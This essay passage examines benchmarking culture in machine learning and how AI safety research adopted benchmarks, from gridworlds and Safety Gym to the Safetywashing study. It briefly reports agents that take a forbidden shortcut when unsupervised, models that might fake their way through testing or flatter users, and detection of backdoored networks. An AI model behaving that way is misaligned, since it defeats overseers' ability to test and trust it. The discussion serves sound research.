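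By this standard, Humanity's Last Exam was mostly an extension. It restored room at the top of the scale, which people badly needed to compare models, but it is still a list of difficult questions with checkable answers. Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy tasks by Kelly and colleagues, is closer to a correction. They objected that ordinary scores hide how unreliably models do simple things, and they built a test to expose that weakness.

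Benchmark researchers can therefore correct their tests, but nothing forces them to. They can instead build a harder test of the same kind, which also lowers the leading scores and lets them go back to improving those scores. Ott and colleagues mapped language tasks and found that researchers never completely stopped setting new records on any task they had taken up. Akhtar and colleagues found that 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined were still in use despite faults that someone had already documented, including wrong answers and test questions that had leaked into training data.

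A fault in the test can also look like a limit of the models. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, models repair real software, and automatic checks test whether each repair works. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had to examine individual failures to discover this, because the score would have been the same if the repairs had been wrong.

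### Results that don't fit

Adversarial examples are probably the closest deep learning has come to a Kuhnian anomaly. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The networks had excellent test scores, which many people had taken to mean that the networks had learned what the objects look like.

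Researchers soon turned the problem of adversarial attacks on image classifiers into a scored task. They limited how far an attacker could change each pixel, counted the share of images that a network still classified correctly under attack, and ranked the defences. A public leaderboard called RobustBench has done this since 2020. This response partly fits Kuhn's account, in which scientists who face a serious anomaly first try to isolate it and give it structure. But a ranking of defences doesn't explain why the networks are vulnerable, and a limit on pixel changes leaves out other attacks, such as rotating the image.

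Other critics complained that the field didn't understand its own methods well enough. In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He meant that researchers had techniques that worked but often didn't know why. Yann LeCun, who had led the work on LeNet-5, objected publicly that engineers have often built useful things before anyone had a theory of them.

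The following year, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made more specific charges and used some of their own papers as examples. One of their cases is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers and makes training easier. The paper that introduced it said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", but never defined this term clearly enough to check the claim. A later paper repeated the explanation as well known, and other work has since suggested that it is wrong. The technique kept raising scores whether or not the researchers using it believed the explanation.

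They also complain that researchers often credit a gain to the wrong cause. Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of published improvements in language modelling (predicting the next word or character) that had been credited to new network designs. When they tuned all the systems equally carefully, the best performer was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design that had hardly changed since 1997. Much of the apparent progress had come from better tuning.

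This case can support either side. The field had been wrong for some time about what was causing its progress, and rising scores had hidden the mistake. But Melis and colleagues exposed it with a benchmark. They could rerun the competing systems on the same data, which is the advantage Donoho claims for shared code and tests. They also needed the patience to write a paper showing that an old method was still good.

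Lipton and Steinhardt agree that such problems correct themselves, but say that this happens through repeated arguments about standards. The field has had many of these arguments. In 1976, Drew McDermott scolded AI researchers for a lack of self-discipline. In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe complained that AI researchers rarely published evaluations, and asked them to measure how well their programs worked and explain why.

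It is hard to say how much effect the recent complaints have had. Lipton and Steinhardt wanted conferences to make room for critical writing, and ICML, another leading conference, now has a track for position papers. Lotfi and colleagues and Diaz-Rodriguez both published their criticisms of benchmarking there in 2026. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges papers on correctness and significance instead of benchmark gains. These are real changes, but Diaz-Rodriguez, citing Lipton and Steinhardt, complains that researchers still judge work mainly by its effect on a single number. The field seems to have given critics a place to publish without much changing how it judges other work.

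Kuhn's physicists complained too. A few months before Heisenberg's new quantum mechanics appeared, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was terribly confused and that he wished he had been a movie comedian. Pauli was desperate because the old methods had stopped working. It is much harder to persuade people to change course when their methods are working better every year, as they were when Rahimi complained.

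Private doubts don't necessarily change what people do, either. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, recruited through the University of Waterloo, about language model leaderboards. Nearly all distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Language-processing researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. This is thin evidence, especially since five of the eight had known little or nothing about such leaderboards beforehand, but it suggests that the pressure comes more from a field's expectations than from faith in the scores.

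### Fewer datasets

A field that tests everything on a few datasets has fewer chances to discover that one of them is misleading. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers use datasets, based on records from Papers With Code. Bernard Koch wrote in his summary of the results, AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), that use had become more concentrated on a few datasets since 2015 across about 130 communities, each working on one kind of task.

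They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every dataset gets equal use and close to 1 if a single dataset gets nearly all of it. For the institutions that create datasets, the coefficient had risen above 0.80, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. Ott and colleagues found a similar pattern among the datasets themselves. The most popular 5% in computer vision appeared in as many papers as the other 95%, and in language processing the top 10% appeared in as many as the rest.

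Some concentration is inevitable, since researchers can compare their methods only if they share tests. A more worrying finding is that papers tended to use datasets made for other tasks, even though their communities had created many for their own. Koch's explanation is partly social. A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still have to use the famous one for the paper to be taken seriously. If he is right, some researchers have already noticed that a test is wrong for their purpose and can't act on it.

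Koch cautioned that the study measured a risk and did not show harm. Language processing was a partial exception, where researchers created more new datasets and borrowed less. The data end in 2021, before the current range of language model tests appeared. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that AI developers published between 2022 and 2025, so there is no longer a shortage of tests, though the count doesn't show how evenly people use them.

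### The exaptation tax

Lotfi and colleagues worry about ideas that disappear before anyone learns what they are good for. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later took on another. For example, some bones in the mammalian middle ear were once part of the jaw.

Ideas can also find uses they weren't developed for. Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and it became essential to general relativity sixty years later. The central calculation in backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. An idea can find a second use only if somebody preserves it until then. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this less likely, because researchers tend to drop work that doesn't score well now. They call this loss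 an "exaptation tax" and expect it to be greatest in safety research, where people don't yet agree on what to measure.

Their main case is researchers' turn from neural networks to support vector machines in the late 1990s. The LSTM, a neural network that can carry information across a long sequence such as a sentence, is part of this case. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and it gained citations slowly for about a decade. It later powered widely used voice assistants and sustained the line of work that led to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

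They also cite a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who modelled communities of scientists choosing between theories. The more closely connected communities agreed sooner, but the loosely connected ones were more likely to reach the right answer. When everybody hears about every result at once, a few unlucky early results can lead them all to drop the better option. A public leaderboard spreads results in this way very efficiently. The model supports the worry better than the historical cases do because it shows how a community of sensible people could make the mistake, though it doesn't show how often that happens in machine learning.

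#### Neural networks won on a benchmark

The history of neural networks could be used to defend benchmarks, since AlexNet won over the field with its score on a test its builders had not designed. Lotfi and colleagues accept that neural translation eventually proved itself on benchmarks too.

The benchmarks of the 1990s may have correctly ranked support vector machines as the better choice for the computers and datasets of the time. The mistake was to treat a ranking of current performance as a forecast. A ranking can't show how much a method would improve with a thousand times more computing power, and nobody in 1998 could have tested that.

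Benchmarks can correct a bad choice of method, after a delay. But this worked for neural networks only because Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and others had kept working on them while other methods ranked higher. If they had followed the scores too, there might have been no AlexNet to enter in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Comparing methods on a benchmark also can't correct a bad choice of task, because every method is scored on that same task.

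#### The record of success

Lipton and Steinhardt dispute the saying "You can't argue with success!" They say that many papers behind the rise of deep learning were careful studies of how networks train, such as comparisons of the mathematical functions applied between layers. They argue that the looser habits came after the success and didn't cause it. Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmark-driven selection has "harvested more than it has planted", because it picked winners from ideas that other people had kept alive for decades.

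Both replies are partly right, but they claim slightly too much. The 2012 AlexNet paper combined several techniques without testing each one separately, and some of them later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt admit that the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for those tests might not have been worth it. The argument about harvesting implies that the supply of ideas will eventually run low, but AI systems have kept improving quickly, and any shortage isn't yet visible in what they can do.

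#### Ideas nobody can see

The hardest objection for Lotfi and colleagues is that nobody can count ideas that were never developed. All their examples are of ideas that survived. They concede this and compare their position to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which ones will matter. For measurable evidence, they cite Klinger and colleagues, who studied 110,000 AI papers and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing.

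The comparison with conservation supports keeping some variety in methods, but it doesn't show how much to spend on it. Funding a neglected method takes money away from methods that work, and most neglected methods are probably neglected for good reasons. Klinger and colleagues' result is evidence of narrowing, but as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, expensive computing and the dominance of large companies could also have caused that narrowing.

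One of their own proposals could provide better evidence. They suggest that conferences rank papers in several ways, with one ranking for novelty and another for benchmark results, and accept the best from each. They would also choose partly by lot among papers of nearly equal merit, as some research funders already do with grants. If a conference did this and followed the papers for ten years, it could compare those it accepted by lot with those it rejected by lot, and check whether papers with weak benchmark results mattered more than their scores suggested. This would give a rough estimate of what reviewers lose by relying on benchmark scores, though it would not recover the lost ideas of the 1990s.

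### Ideas before scores

Diaz-Rodriguez proposes changing the research itself so that researchers make claims specific enough to be shown wrong. A paper would start with an idea about how a system works, derive a "signature" (a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right), and describe an experiment to look for it. Benchmarks would still be useful for checking whether a finding holds more widely, but a higher score would not be the main result.

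Diaz-Rodriguez works through a hypothetical example about how language models stay on topic. Mathematical analysis of a very simple model suggests that the longer the prompt, the more strongly the model should stick to its subject. If the same is true of real models, the text they write should become more similar to the prompt as the prompt gets longer. The experiment takes passages of 10 to 200 words or word fragments from 200 private documents, gives them to several language models as prompts and measures the similarity. It also tests an older kind of network that lacks the mechanism in question and so should not show the pattern. If the similarity stays flat or falls in the language models as prompts get longer, the idea is wrong.

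A flat line here would contradict a prediction, making it a kind of anomaly that benchmark research mostly lacks. The experiment is also cheap to run. Diaz-Rodriguez expects that today's reviewers would reject such a paper for using old models and short prompts, and thinks that demands for newer models and longer prompts mainly keep out researchers without large computing budgets.

Diaz-Rodriguez discusses a good reply from defenders of benchmarks, which is that people who design their own test can adjust it, perhaps without realising, until it confirms what they already believe. A public benchmark is harder to adjust in this way. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that comparison cases, like the older network in the example, can make a purpose-built test just as rigorous. That is plausible, but the proposal also allows exceptions to the predicted pattern and treats dips in the curve as ordinary noise.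 Unless researchers say in advance how many dips are too many, they could protect a favourite idea indefinitely.

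## Why did safety researchers adopt benchmarks, and how far?

AI safety researchers took up benchmarks deliberately, and several of them explained why in print. What they took up is less obvious, because a field can copy one part of another field's way of working and leave the rest. There are four things it might inherit:

| Inheritance | What it consists of in machine learning |
|---|---|
| Tools | Shared datasets or simulated environments, automatic scoring, leaderboards |
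| Standard of success | The rule that a method is better if it scores higher |
| Choice of problems | The habit of working on whatever researchers can score and expect to improve |
| Venues and rewards | The conferences, prizes and jobs that go to people with good results |

A programmer who runs new code on MNIST to check for bugs is using one of the field's tools, but doesn't think a good score would be progress. A theorist can publish at a machine learning conference without reporting a score. The standard of success is probably the riskiest of the four for safety research to inherit, because a company may release a system partly because it got a good safety score.

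### The cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) complained that public discussion of AI accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent machines with badly specified goals. They thought this made the discussion needlessly speculative, and offered five problems that were "ready for experimentation today", which they illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or close its eyes because its designers reward it for seeing no mess. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop, or bring habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. Its owners also can't inspect its work often enough to correct every mistake.

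"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments for each problem. To study the vase problem, a researcher could build a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past many vases without being told to avoid them. (An agent is a program that acts, and it usually learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward.) The researcher would move the vases each time so that the agent couldn't memorise a route. For dangerous experimentation, the paper proposed a suite of toy worlds that might "serve a benchmarking role", with the eventual goal of a single design that avoids catastrophes in all of them.

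Safety researchers mainly took from machine learning its way of choosing problems. Like Kuhn's normal scientists, they picked problems they could expect to make progress on. They were wary of the field's standard of success, and cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In their example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies, because busy cleaners use a lot of them, might pour bleach down the drain. The example concerns the reward inside a system, but the law applies just as well to a score that researchers compete to raise.

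Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the system's design went wrong, so accidents caused by how an organisation uses the system have no obvious place. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of their five problems to real cases to look for such gaps.

### Gridworlds and a hidden score

DeepMind released the first broad test suite a year later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) pointed to MNIST and ImageNet as datasets that had sped up research, and noted that safety had no comprehensive equivalent. The suite covers eight problems, using grid worlds of at most ten by ten squares. An agent typically gets 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point for every step.

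Each world also has a second score, the performance function, which represents what the designers actually want and is hidden from the agent. In one world, a box blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it. The hidden score deducts 10 points for that. If the route that avoids this takes two more steps, an agent that takes the shortest route earns 2 points more in visible reward but ends up 8 points behind on the hidden score. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, which hides the test answers but makes the metric public, this one hides the metric from the agent, because Leike and colleagues wanted to imitate designers who forget to specify everything they care about.

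Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the grids. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score in most of the grids where reward and score differed. In one grid, the agent is punished for stepping on a certain square only when a supervisor is present, and both algorithms learned to take this forbidden short cut when the supervisor was away. The researchers had expected such failures, since neither algorithm could discover the hidden score. The experiment therefore illustrated the problem more than it tested anything, but it was useful because it gave other researchers specific failures to try to fix.

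Leike and colleagues used machine learning's tools in their gridworlds but explicitly did not adopt its standard of success. They wanted general solutions, so an agent trained using the hidden score "would not constitute progress". They also warned that a test suite can reveal problems but can't prove their absence, and hoped that people would develop other methods to complement it. Still, they looked forward to safety competitions on a successor to the suite.

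The tools also influenced the choice of problems. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability (working out what goes on inside a system) and the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. They thought both were important but harder to specify as gridworlds. Kuhn had warned of this kind of neglect, but Leike and colleagues at least said which problems they had dropped and why.

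### Safety as a number

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) went further and proposed a standard of success. It said the first step towards progress on a problem like safe exploration (learning by trial and error without doing damage) is "to quantify it". Researchers at the time defined a safe agent in many ways. Some required it to act on human preferences, some required every mistake to be reversible, and others limited how much its results could vary. They also tested their methods in different environments, which made the methods hard to compare.

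Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the release, proposed that everybody use one definition, constrained reinforcement learning. The designer specifies a reward for doing the task and, separately, a cost for doing harm. If π is the agent's way of behaving, J_r(π) its expected total reward, J_c(π) its expected total cost and *d* a limit that the designer picks, the problem is:

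maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

OpenAI explains the advantage of constraints with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose the car earns $10 a trip, and in an hour it can make five trips carefully or eight trips recklessly with one collision. Reckless driving earns more unless the fine is more than $30, so a designer who guesses $20 gets a reckless car. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

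The benchmark has 18 environments, which combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. It records a "cost" when a robot does something unsafe, such as running into clutter. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting how well the trained robot does its task, whether it stays within the cost limit, and the total cost during training. Cost during training matters because a robot that learns in the real world can hurt people before its training is finished.

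Safety Gym soon overturned a previous result in the field, as defenders of benchmarks would hope. Achiam had earlier helped develop a sophisticated method for this kind of problem, but on the new environments it did worse than simpler methods that adjust the penalty for unsafe behavior during training. Without a shared test, the method might have kept its reputation for much longer.

Ray and colleagues also discuss an objection from alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their users intend. If designers can't be trusted to write down a correct reward, they may get the cost function wrong too, in which case constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that a system could learn its costs from people, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. This is a reasonable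 defense of constraints as part of the solution, but it doesn't show that a lower cost in Safety Gym means a safer system in general, and the benchmark can't show that either.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treated both suites as standard benchmarks of the subfield. OpenAI had expected that developers would eventually measure the "safety" of systems as routinely as their accuracy, and thought governments might use these measures to set standards.

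### Recruiting academics

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) tried to bring many more researchers into safety work. It grouped that work under four headings: making systems withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring the systems, giving them the right aims, and using machine learning to reduce wider risks such as cyberattacks. Some of these topics were familiar and already had benchmarks, so academics could work on them without changing fields. For rare events, the paper called for new benchmarks that would push systems to the point of failure.

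They say that simplified problems help drive progress, but that researchers may want to avoid focusing too heavily on any one of them. For example, they point out that research on adversarial attacks had concentrated on tiny changes to an image's pixels, whereas a malware writer only has to get the software past the detector and doesn't care how different it looks.

This paper adopted machine learning's venues and rewards most openly, and they affected what it said. Hendrycks later wrote that it was aimed at academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). He discussed existential risk as a motive in a separate series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The topics stayed mostly the same, but the paper didn't give the full reason for choosing them.

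Competitions added money and prestige. *Safety timelines* lists three early ones, including a NeurIPS challenge in which entrants had to detect networks that someone had secretly tampered with. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, announced SafeBench, with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Rewarding people for writing a good test rather than for getting the top score on one is unusual in machine learning. It encourages them to think about what to measure, although they still have to produce a benchmark.

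### The case for metrics

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave the fullest argument for this in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which they began in 2022. They argue from the field's record that machine learning researchers are very good at improving almost any property of a system once somebody has defined it and found a way to score it, and that many safety properties might be improved the same way. Researchers can then see even small improvements, and different groups can build on each other's gains. Hendrycks and Woodside thought theory had done less well. Researchers had spent years treating computer vision as applied mathematics before neural networks made most of that work obsolete.

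They also think datasets last longer than methods. Someone who worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still matter in 2022, but could have built a dataset that people still used, or trained students who became professors.

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, also by Hendrycks and Woodside, turns the argument into practical advice. It says that benchmarks capture researchers' attention, and that the hardest part of making one is turning a "nebulous idea" into a metric. A good benchmark gives a single number, because people won't remember eight numbers. Current systems should do badly on it, or researchers will assume there is nothing left to do. It shouldn't need human judges, since relying on them suggests that its makers have no clear idea of what good performance is. It also shouldn't need updating, so that scores stay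 comparable over the years.

Some of this advice is sensible, but the advice on size is a little optimistic. Hendrycks and Woodside want to detect an improvement of 1%, and say that this usually takes at least a few thousand test examples. By the formula for MNIST's margin of error, a system that gets half of 3,000 questions right has a margin of about 1.8 percentage points, though comparing two systems on the same questions removes some of the noise.

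The larger difficulty is that the argument is much more convincing about how to get researchers to work on something than about whether it will be the right thing. Hendrycks and Woodside know that people can game a benchmark, and that solving one doesn't solve the underlying problem. They rely on peer reviewers to notice the gaming, and on new benchmarks to expose what the old ones missed. Their case against theory is also weaker for safety than for performance. A company may not need to know why a design trick raises its scores, but an explanation could help people anticipate a danger that no benchmark covers yet.

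### Thought experiments

Jacob Steinhardt worked on both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, so he does not oppose experiments, but he argues in his blog series *More Is Different for AI* that they are not enough. He contrasts two approaches he calls Engineering and Philosophy. Engineers study the failures of existing systems and extrapolate from them. Philosophers think about very advanced systems in the abstract and are willing to take seriously thought experiments that sound like science fiction.

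People who take the two approaches can agree that a problem matters and still disagree about what to do. For example, both groups want systems to cope with unfamiliar situations. An engineer might work on self-driving cars that fail on unusual roads. A philosopher might expect more data to fix that, and worry instead about situations in which people could not supply the right data even in principle. A benchmark of road scenes would not settle which of them is right.

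Steinhardt's main argument is that machine learning systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew. If that continues, some important failures won't exist in any system that can be tested today, and they may appear too quickly for researchers to wait for them before responding. So people who take the historical trend seriously, as engineers should, have a reason to give thought experiments some weight.

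One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence of sudden changes came from experiments, and that he had given no example of philosophers making better predictions. Steinhardt replied that he didn't think either approach was inferior. He estimated that machine learning is usually 95% empirical work and 5% philosophy, and said he would prefer something closer to an even split.

The objection is a good one, since a record of surprises shows that forecasting is hard, not that armchair reasoning does it well. Steinhardt himself says that his biggest disagreement with Philosophy is that we can learn a surprising amount about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones. But thought experiments can also suggest what to test, which the objection doesn't address. DeepMind's researchers built their grid with the absent supervisor because people had already asked whether a capable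 system might fake its way through testing, not because of a low score. Conceptual work seems hard to replace, and Hendrycks and Woodside's programme needs it too, because somebody has to have the nebulous idea before anyone can turn it into a metric.

### Grades, system cards and regulation

*Race to the Top*, another appeal for safety benchmarks, said that they were still rare, although most of machine learning had benchmarks. They are no longer rare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and calls them an extension of computer science's traditional benchmarking culture.

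AILuminate is one of the most ambitious safety benchmarks. MLCommons, a consortium best known for speed tests of AI hardware, released it at the end of 2024. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 that stay hidden. Other AI models judge the answers, but the setup is otherwise very close to the common task framework that DARPA introduced in the 1980s. Each system gets a grade from "poor" to "excellent". "Excellent" means that fewer than 0.1% of its answers broke the rules. "Good" only means that it broke them about as often as a reference system did, so a buyer who doesn't know the definition could easily read too much into the grade.

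Developers also publish safety scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives the share of answers that were not unsafe for each of several kinds of forbidden request. It also includes results on an adapted version of StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards.

Regulators have adopted benchmarks more cautiously. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists benchmarks among the methods developers can use to evaluate serious risks, alongside red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI predicted roughly this in 2019. But the code sets no passing score, so it adopts benchmarks as a tool without making a high score the standard of success.

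### What the makers of safety benchmarks say

Interviews with benchmark developers offer some evidence on whether safety benchmarks now decide which models companies consider safe. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university. Their benchmarks covered subjects including toxicity, bias and mental health. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers asked open questions about how the developers built their benchmarks and decided when to update them, then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

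The benchmarks' developers wanted people to use them like other benchmarks, to raise scores step by step and to compare models. One also hoped people would use them to hold companies to account. But the developers often didn't know whether anybody was using their work. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but still couldn't tell whether any model developer had adopted it.

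The developers did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations either. Those in industry described constantly changing internal systems that draw on red-teaming, records of real use and user complaints. One thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and another worried that the benchmarks give developers "a false sense" of safety.

The researchers recruited five people through their own contacts and social media, so the study can't show how common any of this is. It still carries some weight because its subjects make safety benchmarks and had little reason to play down the benchmarks' importance. If their experience is typical, safety research has inherited the standard of success mainly in its publications, while companies use other evidence to decide what to release. That would also explain how a model can come with a long table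 of public safety scores that had little influence on the decision to release it.

The interviews also cast doubt on some of Hendrycks and Woodside's advice. The developer who worked on mental health had to hold training sessions and several rounds of labelling before his experts agreed well enough, because even clinicians struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Another developer thought such disagreement was often legitimate, since a stereotype in one country may mean nothing in another, and that a benchmark should represent the range of opinion. On this view, a benchmark's makers may need to keep asking people even when they know exactly what they want to measure.

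The developers also disagreed with the advice about updating, at least in theory. They expected the meaning of "safe" to change, and worried even more that companies would train on published questions. One said that a prompt is valid only until you share it with anyone, and gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) likewise recommends that researchers keep refining their metrics, as safety engineers do in aviation and medicine. Each revision makes old and new scores harder to compare, so the makers of a safety benchmark may have to choose between a stable ranking and an up-to-date test.

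Most of these developers had not made that choice deliberately. Only the one with the expiry dates regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because the work was expensive and brought them little benefit. One had meant to keep improving his, but lost the incentive when he didn't hear whether anyone was using it.

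## Do safety benchmarks repeat the faults of ordinary benchmarks?

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks was urging safety researchers to turn vague worries into metrics. Two years later, he and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety checked what such metrics measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with a model's general capability. Safetywashing is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. A company could train a larger model in the usual way, see its safety scores go up, and advertise this as safety research.

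A score on an ordinary benchmark can similarly rise without much improvement in the ability people think it measures. To find out how far safety benchmarks share this weakness, Ren and colleagues needed a measure of capability to compare them with.

### Safety scores and capability scores

They started with 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense, and 26 chat models of the time. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which looks for the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ from one another as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). If *z₁* to *z₁₂* are a model's rescaled scores and *w₁* to *w₁₂* are the weights, then:

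capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of scores, because models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its day, got 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then compared the capability scores with each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. This ignores the scores themselves and looks only at the order in which they put the models. For *n* models without ties, where *dᵢ* is the difference between the i-th model's two ranks, the formula is:

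rank correlation = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on capability and A, B, D, C, E on safety. C and D are each one place off, so the squared differences sum to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. With only five models, though, unrelated orders would still give a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time.

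Some of the results for chat models were:

| Safety benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
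| Discrim-Eval | Treat demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventures without seeking power or doing harm | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Fail to answer questions about dangerous biology | −0.88 |

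For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore no more distinct from capability than capability benchmarks were from one another. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are not a guide to current models.

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, but scores on tests of behaviour often don't. For example, a model may correctly label flattery as dishonest and still flatter users. WMDP scores have a strongly negative correlation with capability because a model counts as safer on this benchmark when it gets answers wrong, so the score largely measures lack of knowledge. Still, nobody could use WMDP for safetywashing by training a smarter model.

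The choice of metric can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. In a simple case where each answer is right or wrong, it splits into two parts, with *c* for the model's stated confidence and *a* for how often it is right at that confidence:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

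Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part of the Brier score is zero for each. The second part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one, so the stronger model gets a better "calibration" score only because it is more accurate. Among language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric using only the first part had a correlation of 0.20.

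### What a high correlation means

The paper gives two explanations for a high correlation. The benchmark may be a capability test with a safety label, or it may measure a kind of safety that improves as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues call the second explanation the "bitter lesson" for safety research. If it is right, researchers can leave that kind of safety to people who are making models more capable, and work on problems that greater capability won't solve.

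If TruthfulQA measures honesty, its high correlation with general capabilities is good news, because honesty should improve as models become more capable and researchers can work on other problems. If it mainly measures how many facts a model knows, researchers who move on will have stopped working on honesty because of a test that never measured it. TruthfulQA probably supports a narrower claim, that more knowledgeable models repeat fewer myths. That benefits users, but a model can know the truth and still say something else.

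Such a correlation could also arise because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Their capability and safety scores would then rise together even if neither affected the other. This can't fully explain the result for TruthfulQA, whose scores had a correlation of 0.70 with capability even among base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into chat assistants.

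Experiments could separate these possibilities better than correlations can. Researchers could give copies of one model different safety training and see whether their safety scores differ while their capabilities stay the same. They could also train a capable model to deceive users when it benefits from doing so. If that model still scored high on a truthfulness benchmark, the benchmark would be failing to detect the kind of dishonesty people worry about.

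Another approach is to test whether a safety score predicts behaviour elsewhere among models of similar capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with agent benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ranked models on two tests of academic knowledge, removed the part of each safety ranking that knowledge predicted, and compared what was left. AgentHarm, which scores how far an agent gets with harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of jailbreak resistance, which suggests that it measures more than knowledge. But the study covered only 19 models, and the plausible range for the correlation was 0.17 to 0.97. The two tests also ought to agree because both score whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

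#### What to do about it

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They want designers to look for safety properties that don't simply improve with capability, and they want companies to claim progress only when safety has improved relative to capability. The reporting rule takes little effort to follow and seems clearly worth adopting.

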